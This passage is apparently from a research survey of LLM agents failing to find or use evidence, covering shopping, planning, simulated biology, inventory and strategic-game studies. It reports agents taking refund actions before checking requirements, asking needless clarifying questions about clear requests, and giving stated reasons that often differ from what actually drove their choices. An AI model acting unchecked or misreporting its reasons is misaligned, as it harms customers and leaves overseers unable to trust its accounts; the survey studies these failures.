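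Skipping the weight may even be sensible. Suppose one coffee costs $12 for 12 ounces and another costs $15 for 20 ounces. The unit prices are $1.00 and $0.75 per ounce, so a buyer who needs 20 ounces saves $5 by choosing the second. Asking for both weights would cost $20, so if the user pays for the requests, the agent should guess. A specific goal makes the unit price more important, and agents given one were much more willing to pay to find it. The 29% figure shows how strongly costs and wording affect an agent's search, but it is a poor estimate of how often agents make mistakes.

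In another kind of task, only a person knows the missing facts. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The records might show that a vehicle can return at 11:40, while the person in charge knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The agent learns this only if it asks about that vehicle.

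The researchers paired facts that change the best plan with similar ones that do not. For example, a second vehicle might also have a new return time, but the best plan already meets it. Four models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that did not. Their questions were therefore only slightly more likely to uncover a fact that mattered than one that did not.

The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58 to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28% when the researchers supplied all the facts at the start. The models could usually make a workable plan when they had the facts, so most of the failures came from not asking for them.

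A product's position on a page can influence both whether an agent inspects it and whether the agent chooses it. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) separated these two effects in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. Agents were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when models used less reasoning. More reasoning may therefore make an agent rely less on position when choosing among products it has inspected, but it can't help with products the agent never opens.

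### Acting before checking

A correct result can hide an agent's failure to look for evidence. Suppose a customer says that a company charged them twice, and an agent refunds the second charge without checking. If the charge was a duplicate, the refund is correct, but the agent had no good reason to make it.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, count this as a failure. They built 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare administration, and tested five models with two harnesses each. Their scoring software, the Evidence Ledger, tracks which facts an agent has established before each action. The facts must concern the right item, so reading that one charge was $49.99 does not establish the amount of another, even if the two match.

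When the agents only had to judge a proposed action by answering "allow", "block" or "defer", they were right in 77.9 to 97.7% of cases. When they had to investigate and then take one action themselves, they succeeded in 31.3 to 61.1%. When the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, they succeeded in 34.3 to 72.6%. The three groups contain different cases, so the need to investigate may not explain the whole difference.

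Most failures began before the action, when agents stopped investigating too soon or acted before they had checked every requirement. Once they had the required evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly. Tasks with several steps caused further errors, for example when an agent started a step before finishing another that it depended on.

An agent that issues the refund without checking may be treating the customer's word as a proxy for the facts. Lin and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because their software records what an agent saw and did but not what it relied on. In another test, they removed the decisive fact, and agents that had retrieved other relevant information sometimes acted anyway. Those agents may have relied on a weaker signal, or they may simply have expected the action to be acceptable.

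### Wrong diagnoses despite the right experiments

The main evidence on the other side comes from simulated biology. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) created 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 interacting genes and three visible traits. Each organism has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can raise, lower or block a gene's activity and see how the traits change. It must then name the fault before proposing a treatment that returns the traits to normal.

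The researchers could simulate every fault and every experiment, so they knew which experiments would help. For example, suppose a fault in either gene A or gene B leaves a trait at 0.2. If blocking gene C raises the trait to 0.8 when A is faulty but leaves it at 0.2 when B is faulty, then blocking C distinguishes the two faults. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the true fault.

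Seven models ran 6,596 experiments before giving their diagnoses on the 43 organisms in which experiments could rule out at least one alternative fault. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one experiment that distinguished the true fault from an alternative. It then ran a median of 16 more experiments, but only 30% of the diagnoses in these sessions were correct.

An experiment counts toward these figures if it separates the true fault from at least one alternative, but the agent may have settled on a different one. The 91% of agents may therefore not all have seen evidence against the diagnosis they eventually gave. In one session that the researchers describe in detail, the agent did choose against its evidence. It suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. After 14 more experiments, it still named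 G008 as the cause.

#### What the agents chose instead

The agent that blamed G008 went on to treat the organism successfully. Agents often found a treatment without the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both treated all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed 11 correctly and Sonnet only 7.

A wrong diagnosis can lead to a working treatment because genes affect one another. If a faulty gene A makes gene B too active, and B causes the symptom, then lowering B's activity removes the symptom even though A is still faulty. Gogleva and colleagues suggest that such downstream genes could explain why agents are better at treatment than at diagnosis.

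Under this explanation, the agents may be using symptom relief as a proxy. They can easily see whether changing a gene relieves the symptom, and relief is a reasonable sign that the gene is at fault. But the researchers did not test whether this sign caused the wrong diagnoses. A matched control would change only whether the wrong gene could relieve the symptom, and keep the true fault and the distinguishing experiments the same.

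#### Whether the agents understood their results

The agents may also have failed to work out what their results meant. To test this, the researchers took the record of one real session for each of the 43 organisms, nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6, and gave these records to all seven models with varying amounts of help.

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| The record, two possible faults, and the results each fault predicts | 88–100% |
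| The record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The record alone | 37–77% |
| Nothing (the model ran its own experiments) | 9–58% |

The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record and interpret it when they were given predictions of what each fault would do to the organism. Every model did worse without those predictions, so the weak step was making them, which a model has to do before it can compare them with the result.

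The agents therefore had decisive evidence in the sense that a better reasoner could have identified the fault from it. But they probably did not understand it the way the buyer in the dehumidifier example understands that machine A broke down after four months. An agent that doesn't understand the evidence can make the same wrong choice without relying on a proxy.

Models also had trouble recognising uninformative results. When the readings predicted for two faults differed by less than the measurement noise, the models correctly answered that the result did not distinguish between them only 30 to 53% of the time. They usually preferred the fault whose predicted reading was numerically closer to the measured one.

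### Where failures arise when the task stays the same

Comparing biology with web search changes both the task and the models. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) instead tested ten models on the same small search tasks and recorded each stage. They generated 1,000 fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and things. Agents searched these documents, opened some and answered a question.

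In the first experiment, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, a misleading one supporting a wrong answer, and a neutral one. The researchers swapped only the positions of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers. Placing the misleading document first made agents more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase was clear in nine of the ten models and ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5, which declined to choose in 89% of runs, to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the models.

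The models failed at different stages. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those runs. In the 142 runs where it did not open that document, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 runs and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

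The swap shows that position caused the extra mistakes, so this experiment meets the third condition. It is less clear that agents chose against decisive evidence. They could make only three tool calls, so after one search they could open at most two of the five relevant documents. An agent that had read one document for each answer might have had no better way to choose between them than by position.

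#### Wrong hypotheses and dead ends

In a second experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. A user's suggestion is another plausible proxy, because users often know something about their own question. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in accuracy and in how often the search results contained evidence for the right answer. Negative numbers are small improvements.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in how often the evidence appeared |
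|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT models appear to have searched in a way that confirmed the suggestion, so they often missed the opposing evidence. For GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the evidence appeared about as often as before, so these agents must have either not opened it or opened it and still answered wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, like Opus 5, lost no accuracy.

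In a third experiment, researchers filled an agent's history with ten unproductive steps on a dead end and compared this with a neutral history of the same length. After the dead end, Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely to switch to a productive strategy, and most of the other models were 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on an agent's attachment to its own work. An agent that stays on a dead end may never find the evidence it needs.

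### Choosing from noisy measurements

Evidence can also be weak because an agent has measured something only once. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search for a good protein among 160,000 candidates. An agent has 60 measurements, each with a random error of about 7%. It can use each measurement to test a new candidate or retest a promising one. At the end, it nominates one candidate.

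Karim and Keon split the gap in value between the best candidate that exists and the one the agent nominated into two losses. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured, and selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it nominated. If the best candidate is worth 8.8, the best measured one 8.0 and the nominated one 7.7, the agent loses 0.8 through exploration and 0.3 through selection.

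On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 spent 75 to 94% of their measurements on candidates they had already tried. They fell short of the best candidate by a total of 1.00 to 1.14, almost entirely because they had not tried better candidates. They were very good at picking the best of the few they had tried. On a set based on a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried only 2.4 different candidates per campaign on average.

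Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite. It repeated only 14% of its measurements and often nominated a candidate it had measured once. Its selection loss was 0.38, about a third of its total shortfall of 1.07. A simple scripted strategy, which repeated about a quarter of its measurements, lost 0.23 through selection and 0.67 through exploration.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection loss is an example of regressional Goodhart, with a single noisy reading as the proxy. But it differs from a utilization gap because the agent could not see the true values. Karim and Keon replaced the agent's last round with repeat tests of its leading candidates, which recovered about a quarter of the selection loss. They conclude that the agent needed to repeat measurements throughout the campaign. Even the loss at the final choice therefore came partly from gathering too little evidence.

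### Error messages and wrong values

Agents also have to judge whether the information they receive is correct. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools that six models used for tasks such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Some faults produced an error message, as when a tool timed out or no longer existed. With others, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number 20 to 60% off.

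Across 1,920 trials, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when it came with an error message and 58.8% when there was only a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced errors of their own. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions, although they changed their plans more often.

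The absence of an error message is a useful proxy for a correct result, since tools that seem to work usually do. An agent that relies on it alone will miss wrong values that it could have detected. But in some trials, the agent may have had no way to tell that a value was wrong. If an account balance reads $1,300 instead of $1,000 and nothing else mentions the balance, even a careful agent will accept it. An error message also forces the agent to respond, because it leaves the agent without a result to use.

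The missed faults did little measurable damage. Two ordinary runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and trials with wrong values stayed within that variation. Kraishan changed only the value shown to the agent and left the underlying data correct, so later steps could still succeed.

### Why the studies disagree

The researchers use different tests for whether an agent had the evidence.

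| Task | What counts as having the evidence | Where most of the failure arose |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | A gold document appeared in the results | Search, for five of six agents |
| Planning with a person | The person revealed the fact | Asking questions |
| Choosing coffee | The agent requested price and weight | Requesting facts, when this was expensive and the goal vague |
| Refunds and similar actions | The agent checked every requirement | Investigation |
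| Diagnosing organisms | One experiment ruled out an alternative | Interpreting results |
| Fictional documents | The agent opened the right document | Different stages for different models |
| Protein measurements | The agent measured the better candidate | Exploration, for all five models |

The tasks also differ in how hard the evidence is to find. A web-search agent needs about three documents out of 100,000. In the organisms, 19.2% of randomly chosen experiments would have distinguished the true fault from an alternative. If that share were the same in every organism, an agent choosing at random would run at least one such experiment in its first ten about 88% of the time. The 91% in the study is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents searched. They chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

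Evidence is harder to use in the organisms than on the web. A web document often states the needed fact, while an experiment on one gene helps only if the agent can work out how a change would spread through a network it cannot see. When evidence is easy to find but hard to interpret, most of the recorded failures will come after the search.

The result for the organisms depends on how researchers define having the evidence, and a stricter definition could reverse it. Agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty component diagnosed it correctly in 71% of 156 sessions. Agents that had changed it in only one direction were right in 4% of another 156, and those that had never changed it were wrong in all 108. If having the evidence required tests in both directions, only about 45 of roughly 300 wrong diagnoses would count as failures to use it. This definition may be too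 strict, because other experiments can also identify a fault, and agents that already suspect the right gene may test it more thoroughly.

Poor reasoning can also cause a search to fail. In one web-search question, the agent had to identify a place from several clues, in this case Idaho, and name its official bird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, and explained away the other clues. An agent that makes this mistake early may never retrieve a document about Idaho, and the sorting rule will then classify the failure as a retrieval gap. More searching would help little unless the agent also reconsidered the clue.

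A shopping task can test mainly how an agent finds evidence or mainly how it uses it. With only two dehumidifiers and two inspection reports, the agent has little to find, so a wrong purchase probably reflects how it understood or weighed the reports. In one of CAVEAT's large catalogues, the agent may never see the best product. Results on one kind of task are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform on the other.

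## Comparisons of what agents believe with what they do

An agent that has read inspection reports on two dehumidifiers can still buy the worse one. It may have misunderstood the reports, or it may have known which machine was better and bought the other anyway. Researchers call it a knowing-doing gap when an agent states or encodes a correct belief but doesn't act on it. To measure the gap, they need a record of what the agent believed when it chose. Some have the agent write down its belief, and others try to read it from the model's internal activations.

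### The first measurement of the gap

In 2024, two research groups testing models on simple games noticed that the models could know what to do and still fail to do it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Gemma2 27B, a Google model, a set of buttons and 50 presses. Each button gave a random reward around its own hidden average. Pressing the button with the best results so far is fairly safe, but one the agent has hardly tried might give more.

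The researchers told the model to write out a standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, do the calculation, and press the button with the highest score. In a common version of the algorithm, a button's score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the agent knows little about. After ten presses, a button that has averaged 0.5 over five presses scores 1.46, and one that has averaged 0.3 over two presses scores 1.82, so the algorithm picks the one with the lower average. Any button that the agent has never pressed comes before both.

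Across 64 sets of buttons, the model correctly worked out which button had the highest score 87% of the time. But even when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Under the researchers' definitions, these two choices can differ only while some button is untried. The gap in this test therefore comes from the model not trying new buttons, even when its own calculation favors them. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm.

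A good past reward is a plausible proxy for a button's true average, and it may have drawn the model away from the untried buttons. Schmied and colleagues did not test this, but they did vary another salient cue, how often a button appeared in the history of earlier presses. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma2 chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, however small its reward. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time. They showed that the large model could identify the right button and that the small model followed a misleading cue, but they did not show both in the same model.

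Smaller models may also fail at the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test on Qwen2.5-7B with three options. The model reasoned correctly on 13.7% of steps and chose correctly on 41.6% of those. Further training narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its choices.

#### Knowing that a task needs a tool

The term now covers several kinds of failure. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that writes a correct algorithm but then makes mistakes carrying out the steps. That could be a slip in a long calculation, which is different from reaching the right answer and choosing something else.

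Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap in decisions about tools. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, they counted a tool as necessary only if the model could not solve the problem without it. Four models called a tool they did not need or failed to call one they needed in 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. These figures include cases where a model misjudged its own ability and cases where it judged correctly but did not act on that judgment.

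*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures models' judgments separately from their actions. For tasks that always required a tool, it takes the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracts the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3 235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before it answers. Much of the gap on short tasks may therefore come from making models act without reasoning first.

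### STOCKTAKE: 26 weeks of ordering stock

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail after a correct diagnosis. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), agents order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks, with the goal of minimizing total cost. Customers want about 20 units a week. Shipping by sea costs about $4 a unit and usually takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each missed sale costs $20. Every unit in the warehouse or on a ship costs $1 a week, so ordering far too much is expensive.

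Six hidden factors affect that cost: customer demand, the supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality, and the state of the Suez Canal. Each factor switches between normal and bad conditions regardless of what the agent does. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait to unload, and some symptoms are misleading. The supplier's scorecard always rates it one grade too high, and canal traffic falls just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

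Before each order, the agent must explain its decision in a few sentences. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then reads the explanation and lists the factors the agent described as current problems. Deb and Krishnan can therefore compare the agent's stated belief with the hidden truth for each week.

#### Why the reference policy sees only what the agent sees

Comparing an agent with a reference policy that can read the simulation's hidden state does not separate losses caused by missing information from losses caused by bad decisions. Suppose the port will close next week and nothing in the agent's weekly report indicates this. The reference policy would order early and save, say, $1,000. The agent would appear to have wasted that amount, although it had no way to predict the closure.

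Deb and Krishnan's reference policy receives the same weekly report as the agent. It calculates the probability of each hidden condition, imagines about 200 possible futures, and takes the action that is cheapest on average. The researchers also ran a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level each week and ignores every symptom. An agent's skill score is

skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference),

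where each C is a total cost over the 26 weeks. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's score was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent scores 1 if it matches the reference policy, 0 if it matches the simple rule, and less than 0 if it spends more than the simple rule.

The reference policy still has one advantage, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge, because it knows the exact odds that a problem will start or continue, while the agent gets only a description in words. An agent could correctly report that the port is congested but order badly because it expects the congestion to end sooner than it is likely to. Its low score would then come partly from a wrong belief.

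#### Similar diagnoses, very different costs

Deb and Krishnan ran four models once each on the same 50 simulated histories and finished in July 2026. They counted one hidden failure for each unbroken run of weeks in which a factor was in a bad condition, for a total of 283 failures per model.

| Model | Hidden failures named | Average skill score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks with a shortage |
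|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The models usually named a failure within a week of its start, and the two with negative scores were slightly faster than the others. Differences in naming failures therefore explain little of the difference in cost. However, the measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent that named all six factors every week would appear to detect every failure. A few very expensive runs pulled down DeepSeek's average score, but its median was 0.15, so in a typical run it did slightly better than the simple rule.

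#### Too little response and too much

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed in week 16 that the port was congested and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 its warehouse was empty, but it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit and thought more would only add to an "already oversized pipeline". Those units could not get through the congested port. The warehouse had no stock at the end of four consecutive weeks, which cost $660 to $823 each. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the congestion cleared.

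DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It correctly identified the closure, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock, and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already in transit. It still had to pay for these measures after the canal reopened. Its skill score for the run was −1.45.

Claude also sometimes overspent on air freight. Flying in a unit saves $5 if it prevents a missed sale, but wastes most of the $15 if nobody needed the unit that week. In each of the nine scored runs in which Claude did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the difference between its total cost and the rule's. About nine in ten of its air orders in those runs came during a real disruption, so it was mostly overspending in response to real problems.

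Deb and Krishnan also describe GPT-5.4 as responding too little, because it often mentioned quality problems but, in 63% of the histories with such problems, never paid $40 to inspect a delivery. Not inspecting may have been the right decision. At worst, 6% of units are defective, and an inspection rescues about 70% of those, or 0.84 units in a delivery of 20. Each rescued unit saves $15 in repairs and at most $20 from a missed sale, so inspecting a delivery of that size would save at most about $29, which is less than the $40 fee. The savings could exceed the fee only for larger deliveries.

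The share of diagnosed weeks that end in a shortage is also a poor measure of the gap. All four models had more shortages in weeks when they noticed a problem than in weeks when they missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order the agent placed weeks earlier. Costs are a better guide. However, for the two models with negative scores, the researchers read individual runs but did not measure how much each kind of mistake cost.

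### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A model may contain information that never appears in its output. As it processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a fact from those numbers. For example, to test whether a model represents how often its opponent plays A, researchers can record its activations in thousands of games where they know that frequency, find the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts it, and test that sum on new games. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information.

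A probe can detect a belief in a model's activations even if the model does not use that belief when it acts. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the activations so that the probe would read a different belief, then see whether the model acts differently. As a control, they make an equally large change in a random direction.

#### Strategic games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied both methods to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplest game, two players each choose A or B. The prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier moves, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate.

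Suppose playing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 4 and 5 respectively. A model that believes the opponent plays A 30% of the time should expect 3.8 points from A (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2) and 4.7 from B (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 5), so it should play B. The researchers read each model's estimate with a probe, used it to calculate the best action, and compared that action's payoff with the payoff from the model's actual play.

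Acting on the decoded belief would have earned more in about 95% of games. The researchers scored the probabilities that a model gave to both actions, so a model that gave the better action a 90% chance still lost a little, and the 95% figure is not the rate of wrong choices. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on its decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of the rest.

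When Sobotka and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different opponent, the models' choices in this game moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, gpt-oss 20B's choices did so no more often than chance. The decoded belief therefore influenced the models' actions only slightly. Sobotka and colleagues note that the probe may capture only part of a larger representation that the models use to choose.

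The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to calculate expected payoffs. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed their choices considerably but did not reliably improve their payoffs, so they may have been unable to work out the best action even when given the odds. GPT-5.4 mini, tested without probes, showed almost no gap when choosing between two actions but a clear gap when choosing among three.

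One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter rather than the position in the list.

#### A grid with a locked door

Okcu and colleagues studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a grid where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They defined the belief-action gap as the value the agent loses when it doesn't take the action that is best according to its decoded belief. For example, if the agent is probably just left of the key according to that belief, moving right has a high value and moving left would produce a large gap.

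The gap between the agent's decoded belief and its actions fell from 0.467 when it had to act immediately to 0.268 when it could reason first. But the probe identified the agent's exact location in 34.8% of new cases before reasoning and only 13.1% after it. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent act more consistently without making its belief about its location more accurate.

These gap figures depend on the researchers' estimates of how much the agent values each position, which they inferred from its past moves. The estimates correctly predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from poor estimates.

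To test what controls the agent's choice, the researchers also interrupted its reasoning and added one sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. When the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched every time. When that probability was above 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

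Changing the activations had far less effect. An edit meant to produce a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of equal size. The written reasoning clearly influenced the agent's decision, but the model may also have used the information in its activations. The edits could have failed because they changed the wrong part of the model or changed it in the wrong way.

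#### Agents that ask needless questions

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found an edit that did work. Given requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam", their agents often asked which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. To compare needless questions with correct actions, the researchers needed models that did both, and only five of the 13 model families they considered were suitable.

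In four of the five families, a probe showed that the model represented the request as clear even when it asked a question. Changing this representation had no effect on what the model did. But changing the activations along a different direction that predicted whether the model was about to ask turned 72 to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions across the five families. Random changes did this in at most one of 74 cases. The edit was stronger than the normal variation between asking and acting, and a milder version worked only 12 to 20% of the time in the same four families as above.

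The fifth family, Phi-4, asked needless questions less often, and when it did ask one, its activations suggested that it had misjudged the request. One model can therefore ask a needless question because it misjudges the request, while another judges the request correctly but doesn't act on that judgment.

### Whether the reason an agent gives is the real one

An agent's written explanation may be accurate about the world but wrong about why the agent made its decision. In *STOCKTAKE*, an agent that writes "the port is congested" has evidently diagnosed the congestion, but it may have placed its order for some other reason.

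*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested how often a model's stated reason matches the attribute that drives its choice. Models chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For example, the options might be drugs rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Every choice involved a trade-off, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most.

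The researchers used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, a drug that is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety gains 1.5 from efficacy and 2 from safety. Safety therefore contributes most to this choice, even though the model generally gives efficacy more weight.

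These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute that the model named as its reason had the largest calculated contribution in only 61.0% of cases. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42%) than when one attribute was clearly ahead (11%). Some of the matches were also easy, because when an option is better on only one attribute, the model has only one sensible reason to give.

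Freedman and Toni tested which attribute mattered more in 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver calculated from past choices. They removed one attribute at a time. The model's choice changed in 59.2% of cases when they removed the calculated driver and in 36.0% when they removed the named attribute. The stated reasons therefore had some bearing on the choices, but the weights estimated from past choices were a better guide.

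Models may be especially unlikely to mention the cues that matter most for research on proxies. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to recommend one of five invented hotels and randomised the hotels' features and order. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, yet the models mentioned list position in at most 0.7% of their reasons. They also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, although it had a larger effect than position. One model cited the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, but brand had almost no effect across the 12 models.

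A researcher who looked for position bias by reading these explanations would have missed it. The stated reasons did broadly match the main influences, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. Similarly, the agents in ABxLab mentioned the attributes that mattered in their notes, but their order of priority was not clear from what they wrote.

### How far these studies meet the three conditions

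These experiments provide better evidence of what agents knew than most of the shopping studies. A correct UCB calculation is particularly strong evidence because it identifies the option the agent should choose. A correct diagnosis in *STOCKTAKE* is weaker evidence, since an agent can know the port is congested and still not know how much to order. A probe shows only that the information is present somewhere in the model.

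They provide much less evidence that a salient proxy took the place of what the agent knew.

| Experiment | What the agent knew | What may have decided the action | Did the researchers vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, Gemma2 27B | Which button had the highest UCB score | Past rewards | No |
| *STOCKTAKE*, Claude's congested port | That the port was congested | The number of units in transit | No |
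| Strategic games | How often the opponent played A | The letter A | Yes |
| Grid with a locked door | Roughly where it was | A sentence added to its reasoning | Yes |
| Needless questions | That the request was clear | A general tendency to ask | Only inside the model |

The letter A is the clearest example of a salient feature that interfered with a better choice, but it is not a proxy because it had no connection with the payoff. The sentence added to the agent's reasoning is closer to a proxy, since a statement that a move is correct is often good evidence, particularly when it seems to be the agent's own conclusion. Some of the switches may have done no harm, because the agent's second choice was not always worse than its first.

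Claude's empty warehouse looks most like the dehumidifier purchase. Units in transit are normally a good sign that stock will arrive soon, and the weekly report gives their total. Claude knew that congestion made this total misleading but relied on it anyway. It may also have wrongly expected the port to clear within days, in which case the total was only part of the reason. Researchers could separate these explanations by replaying week 22 with and without the total, keeping every shipment listed, and asking the agent when it expects each one to arrive. If the agent gives the same dates in both versions but orders more when the total is missing, the total must have caused the mistake.

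## Practitioner tests and reports from systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulated shops, games and laboratories. There is less evidence about the agents that people and companies use, and much of it comes from practitioners' own tests and accounts.

The same model may choose differently depending on the system it is used in. A developer can send a prompt directly to a commercial model. A consumer product, such as the ChatGPT app, adds its maker's instructions and may add the user's history, a product search or checks on sellers. A business can also build an agent into its own workflow, for example to handle refunds, and give it internal records and rules about when an employee must approve an action.

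Consumer shopping products have also changed quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in November that many shopping chatbots only collected listings and linked to the retailer's site, leaving the final decision to the user. In October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, the e-commerce company Shopify opened a connection that lets any agent search over a billion products, fill a cart and pay.

### Nine models and a fake bargain

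On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manić tested nine commercial models on 6,156 simulated shopping trips for Christmas presents. He explains in Search Engine Journal that he called the models directly and gave them three tools, for searching the listings, asking the shopper a question and buying. He invented ten listings for each of six presents, such as a scented candle and an air fryer. Most listings differed from the others in one respect, such as a higher rating, a lower price or an award.

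On 3,240 of the trips, one of the ten listings was an obviously fake deal. It had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a fifth to a quarter as much as the others. The fake candle, for example, cost $6, while the real ones cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake on 37% of these trips, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random.

| Model | Company and tier | Bought the fake |
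|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic, top | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, top | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, top | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, fast | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google, fast | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI, middle | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google, middle | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic, middle | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | Anthropic, fast | 60% |

Each company's top model did better than its other models, but at Google and OpenAI the fast, cheap model did better than the middle one. Manić guesses that Anthropic's training taught Claude Opus to look for such deals, but the test cannot show whether that is true.

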